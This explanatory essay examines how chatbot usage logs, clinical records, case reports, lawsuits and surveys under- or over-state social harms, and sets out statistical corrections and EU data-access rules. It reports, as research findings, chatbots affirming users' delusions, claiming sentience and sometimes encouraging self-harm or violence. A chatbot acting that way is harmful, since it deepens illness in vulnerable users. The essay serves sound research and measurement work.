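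The offer reduced the chance of getting a prescription by 4.6 percentage points. To estimate the effect of using what was offered, the researchers divided that reduction by the share of people who used it, 17.1%, which gives a reduction of about 27 percentage points.

| Outcome | Effect of the offer | Estimated effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 points | +16 points |
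| Return to the same hospital within two weeks | −1.2 points | −7.0 points |

(Without the offer, about 87% of visits ended with a prescription and 23% included a test. The result for return visits is only marginally significant.)

The division assumes that the offer had no effect on people who ignored it. The hospital also sent patients in the offer group a message encouraging them to use the chatbot. If the message alone made some patients think harder about what they needed, and that lowered prescriptions by one point, the effect of use would be 3.6 / 0.171, or 21 points instead of 27. The estimate also applies only to the kind of patient who takes up such an offer, and the other 83% might have responded differently.

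The conversations are consistent with the records. The chatbot attached a caution to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without any caution 94.5% of the time. Someone with only the log might have guessed that patients would get fewer drugs and more tests, but couldn't have known how large the change would be, or that it occurred mainly with doctors who said they were open to patients' input. In the following months, the same patients still had slightly more tests (1.6 points), while the effect on prescriptions faded.

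Even the hospital's records don't show whether patients were better off. When a doctor doesn't write a prescription, the patient may or may not have needed one. A patient who doesn't return within two weeks may have recovered or gone to another hospital, so medical data also has the problem of unexplained silence.

The study leaves out children, people who missed their appointments and walk-in patients, who make up about a third of outpatient visits. In a survey, patients with the offer reported less satisfaction and less intention to follow their doctor's advice, but only 13% of patients answered, and the response rate was lower among those with the offer (11.0%) than among comparable patients without it (13.5%). The findings about prescriptions and tests are much stronger because they don't depend on who was willing to answer.

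### What psychiatric records pick up

Other researchers started with people who were already ill. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study by Professor Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group, which searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The notes ran from September 2022 to June 2025. Two researchers read every matching note and judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 patients. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. The other categories, including mania and depression, had fewer than five patients each, and the researchers withheld the exact numbers so that nobody could identify a patient.

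Thirty-eight patients are 0.07% of the total, coincidentally the same as OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's estimate is based on what users wrote in one week, whether or not ChatGPT had anything to do with their state, while the Danish figure is based on what staff recorded about psychiatric patients over almost three years.

Staff can't have recorded much of their patients' chatbot use. The search terms appeared in the notes of only 126 patients, or 0.2%. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital, reports that surveys of the general population and of chatbot users suggest roughly 25% to 50% use chatbots for their mental health, but that there are few estimates for patients. If even a tenth of the Danish patients had used chatbots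 this way, that would be about 5,400 people, over 40 times the number identified from the notes.

Nobody asked the Danish patients systematically about chatbots, so the subject came up only if a patient mentioned it or a clinician thought to ask. Clinicians probably wrote it down more often when it seemed to matter. The notes also describe 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms, but 38 to 32 isn't the ratio of harm to benefit, because the notes miss patients who get some comfort from a chatbot and never mention it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots alongside psychiatric care, also describes cases in which patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what the conversations contain.

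The number of notes describing possible harm rose over time. Østergaard says part of the increase is probably due to greater staff awareness, and he calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". He is very likely right that many more went unrecorded. But some of the 38 patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot, and Aarhus University says the study doesn't document a direct causal relationship. Chatbots could therefore have harmed fewer than 38 of the recorded patients, as well as a far larger number whose cases went unrecorded.

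### Single cases

A case report can trace the order of events, which a keyword search can't. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic, but after six weeks he had improved little. His parents noticed him becoming more secretive. He had once spent a few hours on games and social media, but now he spent most evenings alone with a chatbot.

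In a provider's log, he might appear as a new heavy user whose messages became stranger, as if the chatbot had driven him into psychosis. His clinical history shows that he already had delusions before his chatbot use escalated, so the chatbot can't have started his illness, though it may still have made him worse or harder to treat.

In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. Drug use doesn't appear in a chat log unless the user mentions it. In this case, the log would have contained the chatbot's agreement with the patient's delusions but perhaps not the drug use that triggered them.

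Clinicians write up cases that strike them as new or instructive. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* says that Østergaard wants more such reports, written with the patients' consent, as the first of three tracks of research. Requiring consent is ethically sensible, but it makes the reports more likely to cover patients who have recovered enough to agree and who don't suspect their doctors of plotting against them.

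### Logs from people who report delusions

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained actual chat logs, with 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported, or whose relatives had reported, that a chatbot did psychological harm. The researchers found them through an online survey, a support group called the Human Line Project, word of mouth and journalists. They then used a language model to label every message for 28 features, such as whether the user expressed a delusion.

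Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm after 56.4% of these and encouraged or facilitated it after 9.9%. After messages about violence towards others, it encouraged the user in a third of cases, according to the paper's introduction and chart. The figure in the main text is 17%, which looks like the chart's figure for how often the chatbot discouraged violence.

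No provider's published percentages include this much detail about people who were harmed. Journalists had also investigated and corroborated the events in some participants' logs. One participant died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot. The study is therefore strong evidence that a chatbot can agree with a user's delusion over thousands of messages, and that some of these users suffer badly.

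The study by Moore and colleagues can't show how often chatbot users have delusions. All 19 participants showed signs of them because the researchers excluded logs that didn't. The researchers also had no official diagnoses or health outcomes for most participants, and only four participants gave any demographic information. Someone who became deluded and still believes the chatbot would be unlikely to volunteer for a study of harm.

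Cause and effect are also hard to separate within the logs. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. Romance may keep people talking, or people who want long conversations may be more likely to bring it up. Moore and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

In a follow-up study, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) had newer models answer the same user messages from 589 stretches of conversation with 18 participants. The original replies had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, at a rate of 86.2%. The rate for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, was 15.6%, but comparing these two rates overstates the progress. The researchers had picked these stretches because the original replies were harmful, so a second attempt by the same model was bound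 to look better on average. When GPT-4o, the model behind at least 64% of the original replies, answered the same messages again, its rate was 50.3%. The fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is a fairer measure of progress, and it is still large.

In *DelusionEval*, longer conversations made some model behaviour worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the start of a conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This supports the idea that long conversations are riskier, because the researchers controlled how much earlier conversation the model received. But they scored and then discarded each new reply, and left the user's next message unchanged. The study therefore measures what a model would have written to these people, and it is unknown whether they would have fared better if they had read the new replies.

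### What a lawsuit can establish

In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Moore and colleagues, the allegations include dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. According to *DelusionEval*, lawsuits have alleged that GPT-4o intensified users' delusions and suicidal thinking.

A legal complaint is one side's account. It establishes that someone has made an allegation, and it can also establish what a chatbot wrote if it quotes a conversation that the other side doesn't dispute. If the case proceeds, it may bring together evidence that researchers almost never see in combination, such as a complete chat history, medical records and testimony from relatives. A court can then decide whether a company is legally responsible for what happened to one person. If the parties settle, the court may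 make no finding.

Recent conversations on a dead person's phone prove little by themselves. Suppose that one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users dies by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. That would be 80,000 deaths, and many of those people would have used ChatGPT in their last week. A case against the company would depend on what was said in the conversations.

Seven lawsuits also don't establish how many victims there are among 800 million users. A lawsuit over a death needs a relative who can get into the account, finds the conversations and is willing to make them public, as well as a lawyer who thinks the case can succeed. Complaints are therefore unlikely to include a person who died alone with a locked phone.

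### Why cases don't add up to a rate

To find out whether heavy chatbot users are more likely to be hospitalized, a researcher needs to know how many heavy users were and weren't admitted, and the same two numbers for everyone else. Case reports and lawsuits cover only some of the heavy users who came to harm. Usage logs identify heavy users but don't record hospital admissions, and hospital records usually don't show how much a patient used chatbots.

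Imagine a town of 100,000 people. The provider's log shows that 10,000 of them are heavy users, and the hospital admitted 200 people with psychosis in a year. Doctors have reported 20 cases in which the patient was a heavy user. The conclusion depends entirely on how many such cases the doctors missed:

| Heavy users among the 200 patients | Rate among heavy users | Rate among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
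| 20 (doctors reported every case) | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 80 (doctors reported one case in four) | 0.80% | 0.13% |

Heavy users are no more likely than anyone else to be patients in the first row, but six times as likely in the second. The log, the hospital's total and the 20 reports are the same in both rows.

Linking individual users to individual patients would show which row is right, but it wouldn't establish the cause, since people who are becoming ill may chat more in the weeks before they are admitted. Linking patients' names to their private conversations would also be a serious intrusion, which is a large part of why hardly anyone has done it. Chen and colleagues could do it because the hospital itself offered the chatbot.

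### Asking users directly

Anthropic has tried a less intrusive approach, linking what people do with Claude to what they say about their working lives. It launched its Economic Index Survey in April 2026 and sent it to a random sample of Claude users. Anthropic used what it calls privacy-preserving methods to link about 9,700 people's answers with up to 20 of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June.

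Managers made up 23% of the survey's respondents, but only 4% of Claude sessions involve management tasks. Managers apparently use Claude for other work, so anyone inferring occupations from logged tasks alone would miss most of them.

One in ten respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year, and 38% of those attributed this to AI. Respondents worried more about others, and more than a third thought a junior colleague had over a 60% chance of losing their job.

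People who delegated whole tasks to Claude more often were more optimistic about what AI would do to their pay, job security, chance of finding new work and three other aspects of their jobs. The inference that delegating to AI is good for workers has the same weakness as the one about loneliness, because workers who already feel secure, or who already like AI, may be the ones who delegate. Anthropic says it can't rule this out entirely. It found that the results hardly changed after adjusting for how long people had used Claude, a proxy for enthusiasm, but many people start using a tool early because their employer tells them to.

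The sample also differs greatly from the general workforce. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. Only 12% were women, and they delegated less than men even in similar occupations (by 7.3 percentage points). If the link between delegation and optimism holds for women too, the overall results are somewhat more optimistic than they would be with more women in the sample. The survey's minimum of five sessions also excluded anyone who answered and then gave up on Claude before the middle of May.

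All of these answers are expectations or opinions. Anthropic acknowledges that "usage data only carries so much information" and expects AI's economic effects to show up in employment and productivity figures as well as in its logs. To find out whether the one in ten who feared for their jobs were right, Anthropic would have to reach the same people again a year later, including any who had stopped using Claude.

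## Correcting for the gaps, and what each correction assumes

Following up with people who have stopped using a chatbot takes months and requires their consent. Researchers can also adjust existing figures, but every adjustment depends on an assumption about people who aren't in the data. The economist Charles Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, so it makes sense to start with the method that needs the weakest assumptions.

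### Worst-case bounds

Nobody knows the rate outside the log, but it can't be below 0% or above 100%, and Manski's worst-case bounds come from putting both extremes into the coverage formula. In the invented crisis example, where the log covers 80% of users and shows a rate of 0.2%, they are

lowest: 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 0% = 0.16%

highest: 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.16%

The gap between the lower and upper bounds always equals the missing share of users, here 20 percentage points. For a rare trait such as being in crisis, the upper bound is useless because it assumes, implausibly, that every missing user has the trait. For a common trait, the bounds can be narrow enough to show whether most users have it. If 70% of users in the log had asked for help with writing, the true share would be between 56% and 76%, a majority even if none of the missing users had asked.

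Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the missing users' crisis rate. If it is between half and five times the logged rate (0.1% to 1%), the true rate is between 0.18% and 0.36%. But no published data support a limit of five times over one of ten times, and the higher limit would raise the upper end to 0.56%. Even assuming only that missing users are at least as troubled as logged users is risky, because many of them are office workers on business accounts, who may be less troubled.

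Bounds can also show how much the missing data would have to differ from the sample to overturn a conclusion. OpenAI hasn't published what share of ChatGPT's messages its 2025 sample could have included, but suppose it was 80%. For relationships and personal reflection to make up 10% of all messages, rather than the reported 1.9%, they would have to make up about 42% of the missing ones ((10% − 0.8 × 1.9%) / 0.2), which is hard to believe.

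Correcting a trend requires an assumption about how the ratio of the missing users' rate to the logged rate changes over time. Suppose the logged crisis rate rose from 0.2% to 0.3% from one month to the next while coverage stayed at 80%. If the missing users' rate could be anywhere from half to five times the logged rate in each month, the true rate was between 0.18% and 0.36% in the first month and between 0.27% and 0.54% in the second, so it may have fallen. If the ratio is unknown but was the same in both months, the true rate rose by half, as the logged rate did.

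All of these ranges depend on the labels being correct. Under the invented error rates for OpenAI's figure on psychosis and mania, the true rate could be 0.025% to 0.12% among the users it examined. If those users were 80% of the total, and the rest had between half and five times their rate, the range for everyone would be about 0.02% to 0.22%, or 180,000 to 1.7 million of 800 million weekly users.

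### Weighting to known totals

Weighting gives more influence to people from groups that are underrepresented in the sample. Say a chatbot has 1,000 users, half of them under 30, and the log covers 400 of the younger users but only 100 of the older ones. In the log, 10% of the younger users and 2% of the older ones use the chatbot for emotional support, or 42 out of 500 overall (8.4%). Weighting each younger user by 500/400 and each older user by 500/100 restores the right age mix and gives 6%.

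The weighted figure is correct if the missing people behave like the logged people of the same age. If they are instead twice as likely to seek emotional support, the missing younger users add 20 people and the missing older ones add 16. The true figure is then 78 out of 1,000, or 7.8%. The raw figure was 0.6 points too high, and the weighted one is 1.8 points too low. Weighting made the estimate worse because it removed only one of two errors that had partly cancelled each other.

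A provider can weight on whatever it records both for users who opted out of training and for those who didn't. That presumably includes country, plan, sign-up date and number of messages, which it can record without reading conversations. It doesn't include loneliness, a recent diagnosis or the wish to hide something from a partner, which are the most likely reasons for opted-out users to differ in ways that matter for social effects. Weighting on the number of messages would help a little if distressed people write more.

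Weighting also can't make a sample represent a group it leaves out entirely, such as self-declared minors in OpenAI's sample. Large weights reduce precision too, so the 500 people in the example give estimates only about as precise as those from 320 people in a properly balanced sample. This loss matters in a survey but hardly at all in a log of a million conversations.

### The Heckman selection model

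When the missing differ in ways that nobody recorded, a researcher can try to model the process that made them missing. The economist James Heckman's method uses two equations. The first describes how likely a person is to be in the data:

s = a·z + u, and the person is in the data if s is above zero

Here z stands for recorded traits such as age and plan, a for the weight of each trait, and u for everything unrecorded. The second equation describes the outcome, such as a distress score:

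y = b·x + e

Again x stands for recorded traits and e for everything else. The trouble comes when u and e are correlated, for example because a secret illness makes people both distressed and inclined to opt out. If both follow a bell curve, then among people in the data

average y = b·x + r × σ × λ

where r is the correlation between u and e, σ is the standard deviation of e, and λ depends on how likely someone with those traits was to be in the data. It is about 0.2 for a person with a 90% chance and 0.8 for one with a 50% chance. With r at −0.3 and σ at one point, the log understates average distress by about 0.06 points in the first group and 0.24 in the second. The researcher estimates the first equation from everyone, including the missing, then calculates λ for each person in the data and adds it to the second equation as an extra variable.

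This is reliable only if z contains something that affects whether people are in the data but not the outcome. Otherwise, λ is just a function of the traits in x, and the result depends on the bell-curve assumption, which nobody can check for people they never observed.

Few natural candidates exist, but a provider could create one. Suppose it shows a random half of users a reminder that they can opt out. Without the reminder, 95% of users stay in the log, and 0.30% of those who stay show signs of crisis. With it, 80% stay, and 0.20% of those show signs of crisis. As a share of all users, logged crises drop from 0.285% to 0.16%. The 15% of users who left because of the reminder must account for the difference, so their crisis rate was 0.125% / 15%, or 0.83%. The rate is still unknown for the 5% who opt out even without a reminder. If they resemble the people who left because of it, the true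 rate among all users is 0.33%.

This calculation fails if the reminder makes the remaining users more guarded about what they write, because the reminder then affects the outcome as well as who remains. Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI users used a Heckman correction and offered everyone the same $20 for their chats. If the researchers had varied the payment at random, they could have used the amount in the same way as the reminder.

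### Which gaps each method can fill

| Gap | Bounds | Weighting | Selection model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training opt-outs | Yes, given their number | Partly | Yes, with a random reminder |
| Deleted chats | Yes, given their number | Poorly, because people delete by topic | In principle |
| Business accounts and API traffic | Yes, given the volume | Only for kinds of customer in the sample | Rarely |
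| Declared minors | Yes, given their number | No | No |
| People who stopped | Yes | Partly, using what they wrote before leaving | In principle |
| Other chatbots | Yes, with survey counts | Poorly | No |
| Off-platform outcomes | No | No | No |

For off-platform outcomes, the log contains no reliable observation for anyone. Coverage is then zero, and the bounds run from 0% to 100%.

Wrong labels need a separate correction, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from the measured rate, then divides the result by the share of real cases caught minus the false-alarm rate. If the measured crisis rate is 0.18%, and the classifier catches 80% of real cases with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the corrected rate is (0.18 − 0.1) / (80 − 0.1), or 0.1%. If the false-alarm rate were 0.15% instead, the corrected rate would be 0.04%. The correction therefore depends on how accurately the classifier's error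 rates have been measured, and for rare traits this requires a very large test.

### What outsiders could do with Claude's log

Every method so far depends on numbers that only the provider has, so it matters who can access the log. Anthropic's pilot with three outside groups is the most open arrangement to date, and Anthropic believes it is the first in which outsiders have run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

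Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026) reports that the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford and the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford each studied about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied about the same number of Claude Code conversations. All the conversations came from April and May 2026 and from the Free, Pro and Max plans, with no Team, Enterprise or API data.

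The Claude Code sample included only people who had opted in to letting Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic mentions no such rule for Claude.ai, which is further evidence that opting out of training doesn't usually remove people from its research on chat. METR's sample therefore lacks both employer-managed accounts and individuals who refused to let their data be used for training, an awkward gap in a study of how much time coding agents save.

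The Stanford lab asked what work people bring to Claude and who directs it. In over half of the conversations, someone delegated a task that affects other people or is hard to undo. The person set the direction and Claude assisted in nearly three-quarters of conversations. Friction was common, and the lab considers much of it productive because it pushes people to clarify what they want. Researchers can't tell from the log whether the resulting contract or letter was any good.

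Researchers at Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude. Users tended to have positive feelings when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. The pattern of absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled one from a separate study of web browsing. These early results don't show that Claude's warmth cheers people up, since cheerful users may draw warmer replies. Claude also judged both sides of each exchange from the same text. Anthropic points out that its original accuracy tests covered conversation topics, so its published accuracy figures don't apply to clusters based on users' emotions or the model's behaviour.

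METR compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI to the time they actually took. Its sample spanned a model release, and the early results suggest that newer models save more time, though developers may bring different tasks to a new model. METR found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. But estimates could correlate with the true times and still all be twice as high, which would inflate the savings.

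The researchers wrote questions, Anthropic ran them, and the researchers saw only tallies and descriptions of clusters, not the conversations. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, and a second run on the same data would produce different clusters. The instructions for writing the descriptions favour naming harmful behaviour clearly, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic strongly recommends against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. It suggests using fixed categories for that, and clusters to illustrate what each category contains.

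The design also prevents researchers from following anyone over time, because each study drew its own random sample. The pilot let outsiders influence the questions, but it didn't fill the gaps in the log.

### Anthropic's power of review

Anthropic's agreements with the groups limited its review to user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups can publish findings that embarrass the company. Anthropic requested corrections to their first write-ups, and says the corrections concerned descriptions of its method.

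Before sharing any results, Anthropic's staff read every cluster. They altered or removed clusters that described how users had got round Claude's safeguards, and told the researchers why:

| Group | Clusters altered or removed | Conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

(The Oxford figures leave out one whole question, which Anthropic removed because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters.)

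Because Anthropic published these shares, the bounds can be calculated. Even if every affected conversation in the Stanford study belonged to a single topic, that topic's share would rise by only 4.28 points. That is a small change for a common use but a very large one for a rare harm. People who try to get around safeguards may well be unusual in other ways too.

Anthropic has been candid about this, and the contracts seem fair. But it chose the groups, partly because it already knew them. It also paid for the runs, checked the questions with its lawyers and had the final say on which data to share. In a dispute, "confidential information" could also be interpreted broadly. The pilot is good evidence that Anthropic will let outsiders ask questions it might not have asked, but weaker evidence of how it would treat a critic with no existing relationship who wanted to study, say, whether Claude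 makes psychosis worse.

Anthropic also asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to attack the results. The testers had two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credits with an offer of more, and a document listing the harms to look for. They couldn't identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the software's wording. The audit tested what an outsider could learn from the published results, not how Anthropic handles conversations internally.

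In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will protect people better but also hide more rare cases. If the minimum were 100 users, a study would need at least a million conversations to have an even chance of showing a pattern found in one of every 10,000 conversations.

### What European law adds

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act takes some of these decisions away from the company. It requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being among these risks. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and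 OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to ChatGPT, though perhaps not to all of it. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's web search, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Someone who confides in ChatGPT may never trigger a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but this is unsettled. ChatGPT appears to be the only stand-alone chatbot on the Commission's list. A companion app with ten million European users would fall outside these rules, however vulnerable its users were.

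Researchers have two routes to data. For public data, such as posts on a social network, they apply directly to the company. The Commission has shown that it will enforce this right. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* puts the part of X's fine that concerned public data at €40 million. ChatGPT conversations are private, so research on their social effects would mostly need the second route, in which a national regulator vets the researchers and their project. For most of the big companies, including OpenAI, that regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

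The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the rules for that second route. Its examples of data that researchers can request include users' profile information and engagement histories, content moderation records, and results from tests of new features. The regulation doesn't mention chatbot conversations, but says the list may evolve. The regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment that the data never leave. If a company objects that it lacks the data, the regulator can check whether they exist. Commercial considerations alone don't automatically justify refusal, but they can lead to stricter conditions.

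The law can't recover zero-retention conversations, because they no longer exist. But it might help a great deal with counts, such as how many European accounts OpenAI leaves out of each study, and with the reasons for leaving them out.

Researchers have received very little data so far. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social-media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the rejection of their own application. As of September, regulators had approved none, according to Bruns's notes on a talk that month by Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German institute GESIS, in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

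Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote earlier that month that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. AlgorithmWatch says only that it made a request, so Weller's account is probably right.

Applicants face demanding conditions. Those Weller listed include an academic affiliation, independence from commercial interests, recognised security standards and a separate application for each platform, which makes it hard to study people who use several chatbots. According to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*, Victor Alamercery of the Commission acknowledged at a Paris meeting in November that researchers who receive data will still have to cross-check it, because the platforms produce it themselves.

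### Why providers can't simply include everyone

Providers have made promises about much of the missing data, so they can't simply close the gaps by analysing everything. A user who deletes a chat has asked the provider to get rid of it, and a business with zero retention has a contract. Opting out is less clear-cut, because OpenAI's setting mentions only training. Still, someone who switched it off to keep a confession private would reasonably feel misled if they learned that a research team's software had labelled it.

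Breaking these promises could also make the data worse. Suppose users delete 40 of every 100 sensitive chats. A provider that studied deleted chats would briefly have all 100. If users then found out and took half of their sensitive chats elsewhere, it would have 50, fewer than the 60 it had when it studied only the chats users kept.

Privacy matters most for the people the research is meant to help. Anthropic's guidance to its testers treats narrowing a cluster to twenty people who want to end a relationship as worse than narrowing one to twenty who like swimming. That seems right, but it means the most sensitive subjects need the largest minimum groups, so they are the most easily left out of the results.

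A provider can avoid part of the conflict by counting people without reading what they wrote. This is enough to publish the size of a missing group, but the provider has to ask permission to learn how much that group differs from the users in its data.

Without breaking its promise to opted-out users, a provider could, for example, ask a random sample of them whether one study may include their last month of chats. If 10% of users have opted out and 30% of those asked agree, the unknown share falls from 10% of users to 7%. Those who refuse may be the most distressed of all, but the worst-case bounds still narrow by three percentage points, apart from sampling error.

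### Panels, donated chats and linked surveys

A consented panel would go further. Researchers would recruit a random sample of adults, record their use of every chatbot with their permission, and regularly ask them about their health, work and friendships. The panel would cover people who quit, people who use several chatbots and people who use none.

The drawback of a panel is its small size. In one as large as Pew's survey of about 5,000 Americans, about 2,450 people would use chatbots. If OpenAI's rates applied to them, about two would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and about four would show suicidal planning or intent. People also behave differently when they know someone is recording them, and the most troubled may refuse to join. A panel is the best of these methods for studying common effects, such as spending less time with friends, but it is close to useless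 for studying rare emergencies.

Data donation is cheaper, works for companion apps and needs nothing from the provider except an export button. But an export can't restore deleted chats, and few people donate. Among the 21% of Character.AI participants who gave their chats to Zhang and colleagues, 92.9% had at least one companionship conversation. If we assume nothing about the other 79%, the share of the full sample who had one could be anywhere from 19% to 98%.

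Surveys linked to logs, like Anthropic's survey of workers, can combine a large sample with questions about life outside the chat. They would be much more useful if providers invited people at sign-up, got permission to contact them again, and continued to survey them after they stopped using the chatbot. Randomly varying how much people are paid to take part would also give researchers what a selection model needs, a variable that affects who responds but should not affect their answers. The provider still controls the link between surveys and logs, though, and people may hold back if they think the company will see their answers. A university could run the survey and keep the names, while the provider supplied only usage figures labeled with a code for each person.

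No single design covers both rare crises and the general population. A sensible programme would use a random panel to estimate common effects and logs to estimate rare ones, with bounds wide enough to account for the people missing from the logs. Donated chats and clinical records could then show what the rare cases look like.

### What a usage report should state about its coverage

Providers could make their existing studies much easier to interpret by adding a few numbers. The examples here are invented:

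| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Share of active accounts and of messages that the sample could have included | 78% of accounts, 84% of messages |
| Share of accounts removed by each exclusion | Business plans 9%, opt-outs 6%, declared minors 4%, logged-out visitors 2%, bans 1% |
| Main result as a share of people as well as of messages | 1.9% of messages, from 14% of accounts |
| Share of accounts active at the start that had stopped by the end | 31% |
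| Share of real cases the classifier catches, and its false-alarm rate | 85% and 0.2% |
| Minimum group size, and share of conversations it hides | 50 accounts, 3% |

From the first row alone, a reader could calculate that if the missing messages were between half and five times as likely as the included ones to be about relationships, the true share would be between 1.7% and 3.1%.

Each figure needs a definition, because a visitor without an account may be counted several times, and deleting a chat removes messages but not a person. Most of the figures are counts that a provider probably already has. The error rates take more work, since someone has to label a large set of conversations that users have agreed to share.

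A company that doesn't want rivals to know exactly how much of its traffic comes from businesses could publish a range. If OpenAI reported that its sample covered between 70% and 80% of users, the crisis rate in the invented example would lie between 0.17% and 0.44%, on the same assumption about the missing users. That range is wider than the 0.18% to 0.36% implied by an exact figure of 80%, but far better than leaving readers to guess the coverage too.

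Outsiders would still have to trust the counts. That may change for ChatGPT in Europe, because its new status requires independent audits. An auditor with access to the log could check whether the stated coverage is right.
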